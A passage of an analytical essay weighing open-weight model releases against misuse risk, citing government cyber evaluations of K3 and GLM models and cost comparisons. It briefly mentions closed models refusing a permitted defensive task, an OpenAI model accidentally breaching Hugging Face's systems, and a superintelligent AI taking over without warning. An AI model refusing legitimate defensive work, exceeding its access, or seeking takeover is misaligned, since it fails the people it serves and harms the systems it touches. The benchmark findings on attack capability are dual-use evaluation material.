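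His reason is that governments react strongly to small disasters. He expects criminals to use open models for some expensive hacks, after which a frightened public will demand restrictions, long before the internet collapses. He applies the same reasoning to bioterrorism. Most attempts kill nobody, and AI should make attackers twice as effective before a thousand times as effective, so a small attack would come first and serve as a warning. He contrasts this with a takeover by a superintelligent AI, which would try to give no warning.

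The weak point, as Alexander acknowledges, is that bioterrorism is rare and AI improves fast. There may be no attack while AI helps attackers only a little. A government that panics after the first attack can stop the next release, but it also can't recall the model the attacker used.

### Who gains from testing, and who needs the models

Mandatory testing also has critics, because a large lab can spread the cost over billions of dollars in revenue and a start-up can't. The industry proposals that Amodei praises would exempt less capable models, including those from start-ups and universities, but small models are improving too. In August, Artificial Analysis gave Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B, which can run on a good laptop, a score of 52, one point below GLM-5.2, which has nearly 28 times as many weights. If the threshold for testing stays fixed while models like Qwen keep improving, small developers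 will eventually have to test theirs too.

A subtler disadvantage for open developers is that a closed lab can pass a test partly because of its filters and account checks, which an open developer can't count on. Open developers see this as a rule written for incumbents, though Amodei would presumably see it as an accurate measurement of the difference in risk.

Z.ai has shown that a model can be tested before release and still be released openly. It withheld the weights of its next model, GLM-5.3, for two weeks while selected security partners evaluated it, then published them under the MIT licence, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. That delay is tolerable, but Z.ai set its own standard, and a start-up waiting for a response from a government office might wait longer.

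The best example for the open side is the download site Hugging Face's response to a breach in the summer of 2026. An OpenAI model breached its systems, in what Willison classes as an accidental cyberattack, and Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate. Investigating a breach means showing a model hostile code and asking what it does, and a closed model's filters are likely to block such requests. Mowshowitz mentions a similar report, passed on by Sacks, that K3 had done a defensive task that Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol refused.

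The incident shows that defenders sometimes need a model that will handle dangerous material, and that keeping a model closed doesn't guarantee it will behave safely. It doesn't show that defenders gain more than attackers, since attackers can use GLM-5.2 just as freely. A closed lab could meet part of the need by giving trusted investigators a less filtered model. OpenAI and Anthropic already do something similar by requiring organisations to register for their strongest hacking models, but registration takes time and the lab can refuse access.

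### What a released model adds

On a simple accounting, a developer should publish a model if the total benefit exceeds the added probability of a disaster multiplied by the harm the disaster would do. Cheap coding for a million programmers raises the benefit but provides no information about the probability or the harm, so even proving Jin's 83-fold saving beyond doubt wouldn't address fears of a rare catastrophe.

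That person also has to show that K3 would help with an attack more than the existing alternatives do, because the calculation needs the *added* probability. In July 2026, a criminal could already download GLM-5.2, search the web or try to trick a closed model.

The most useful published numbers come from UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint evaluation of K3 by the British and American governments' AI testing bodies. In one test, ExploitBench, a model tries to turn each of 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser into a working attack, and is scored on how far it gets. K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 24%. K3 never reached the most serious stage, where the attacker can run any code on the target. The strongest closed models, tested with their safeguards off, reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

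The other test simulated a break-in to a company network of about 20 machines, a 32-step attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 reached step 11 on average, K3 step 17, and the best American models step 28.5. K3 completed the attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models completed it in six and seven.

K3 gave attackers a capability they couldn't previously download, though it was considerably less capable than the best closed models. It succeeded in one of ten runs, but an attacker can try repeatedly. If the true success rate is one in ten and the attempts are independent, ten attempts give about a 65% chance of at least one success. That rate is very uncertain after only ten runs. Repeated attempts would also be harder on a real network with defenders and penalties for setting off alarms, which the simulation lacked. K3's safeguards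 did not interfere at any point.

The low prices that appeal to programmers also help attackers. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that one long attempt at the same simulated break-in cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. V4-Pro got less far, so these costs are not for equal results. But on a smaller task that V4-Pro and Opus 4.5 both solved every time, V4-Pro cost $0.28 and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50.

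In AISI's tests, GLM-5.2 was four to seven months behind the closed models in hacking ability, compared with six to ten months for the open models it tested through most of 2025. AISI treats this gap as time for defenders to use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before anyone can download an equally capable model. If that is right, the risk of an open release depends partly on how well defenders have used that time, and delaying a release by a few months could be useful even if the model eventually comes out.

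When GLM-5.3 appeared in August, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded by warning about open models with hacking skills near the state of the art. His company had signed the letter only weeks earlier. In September Anthropic published a comparison that partly supports his warning. On 100 tasks from its internal test of attacks on software, GLM-5.3 took full control of a program's execution in 4% of trials, compared with 6% for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced in April and considered too dangerous for general release. GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 never did so.

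Anthropic competes with Z.ai, and outsiders can't repeat its internal test. The rates are also low enough that the difference between 4% and 6% could be luck. Still, the increase from zero is the right kind of evidence, because it compares the new open model with the one people could already download. It doesn't show that GLM-5.3 equals Mythos in every respect. Mowshowitz thinks the ability to combine many such skills and work alone at scale sets Mythos apart, and Anthropic's figures for single exploits don't measure that ability.

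The evidence is much thinner for biology, where Amodei and Alexander see the worst possible outcomes. CAISI, the American testing body, found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than the American models it used for comparison. This doesn't show whether the answers would help anybody make a weapon beyond what they could learn elsewhere. Mowshowitz complains that nobody routinely tests open models for this. Until someone does, neither the people who fear an engineered pandemic nor the people who want a particular model released can say how much its release would add to the danger.
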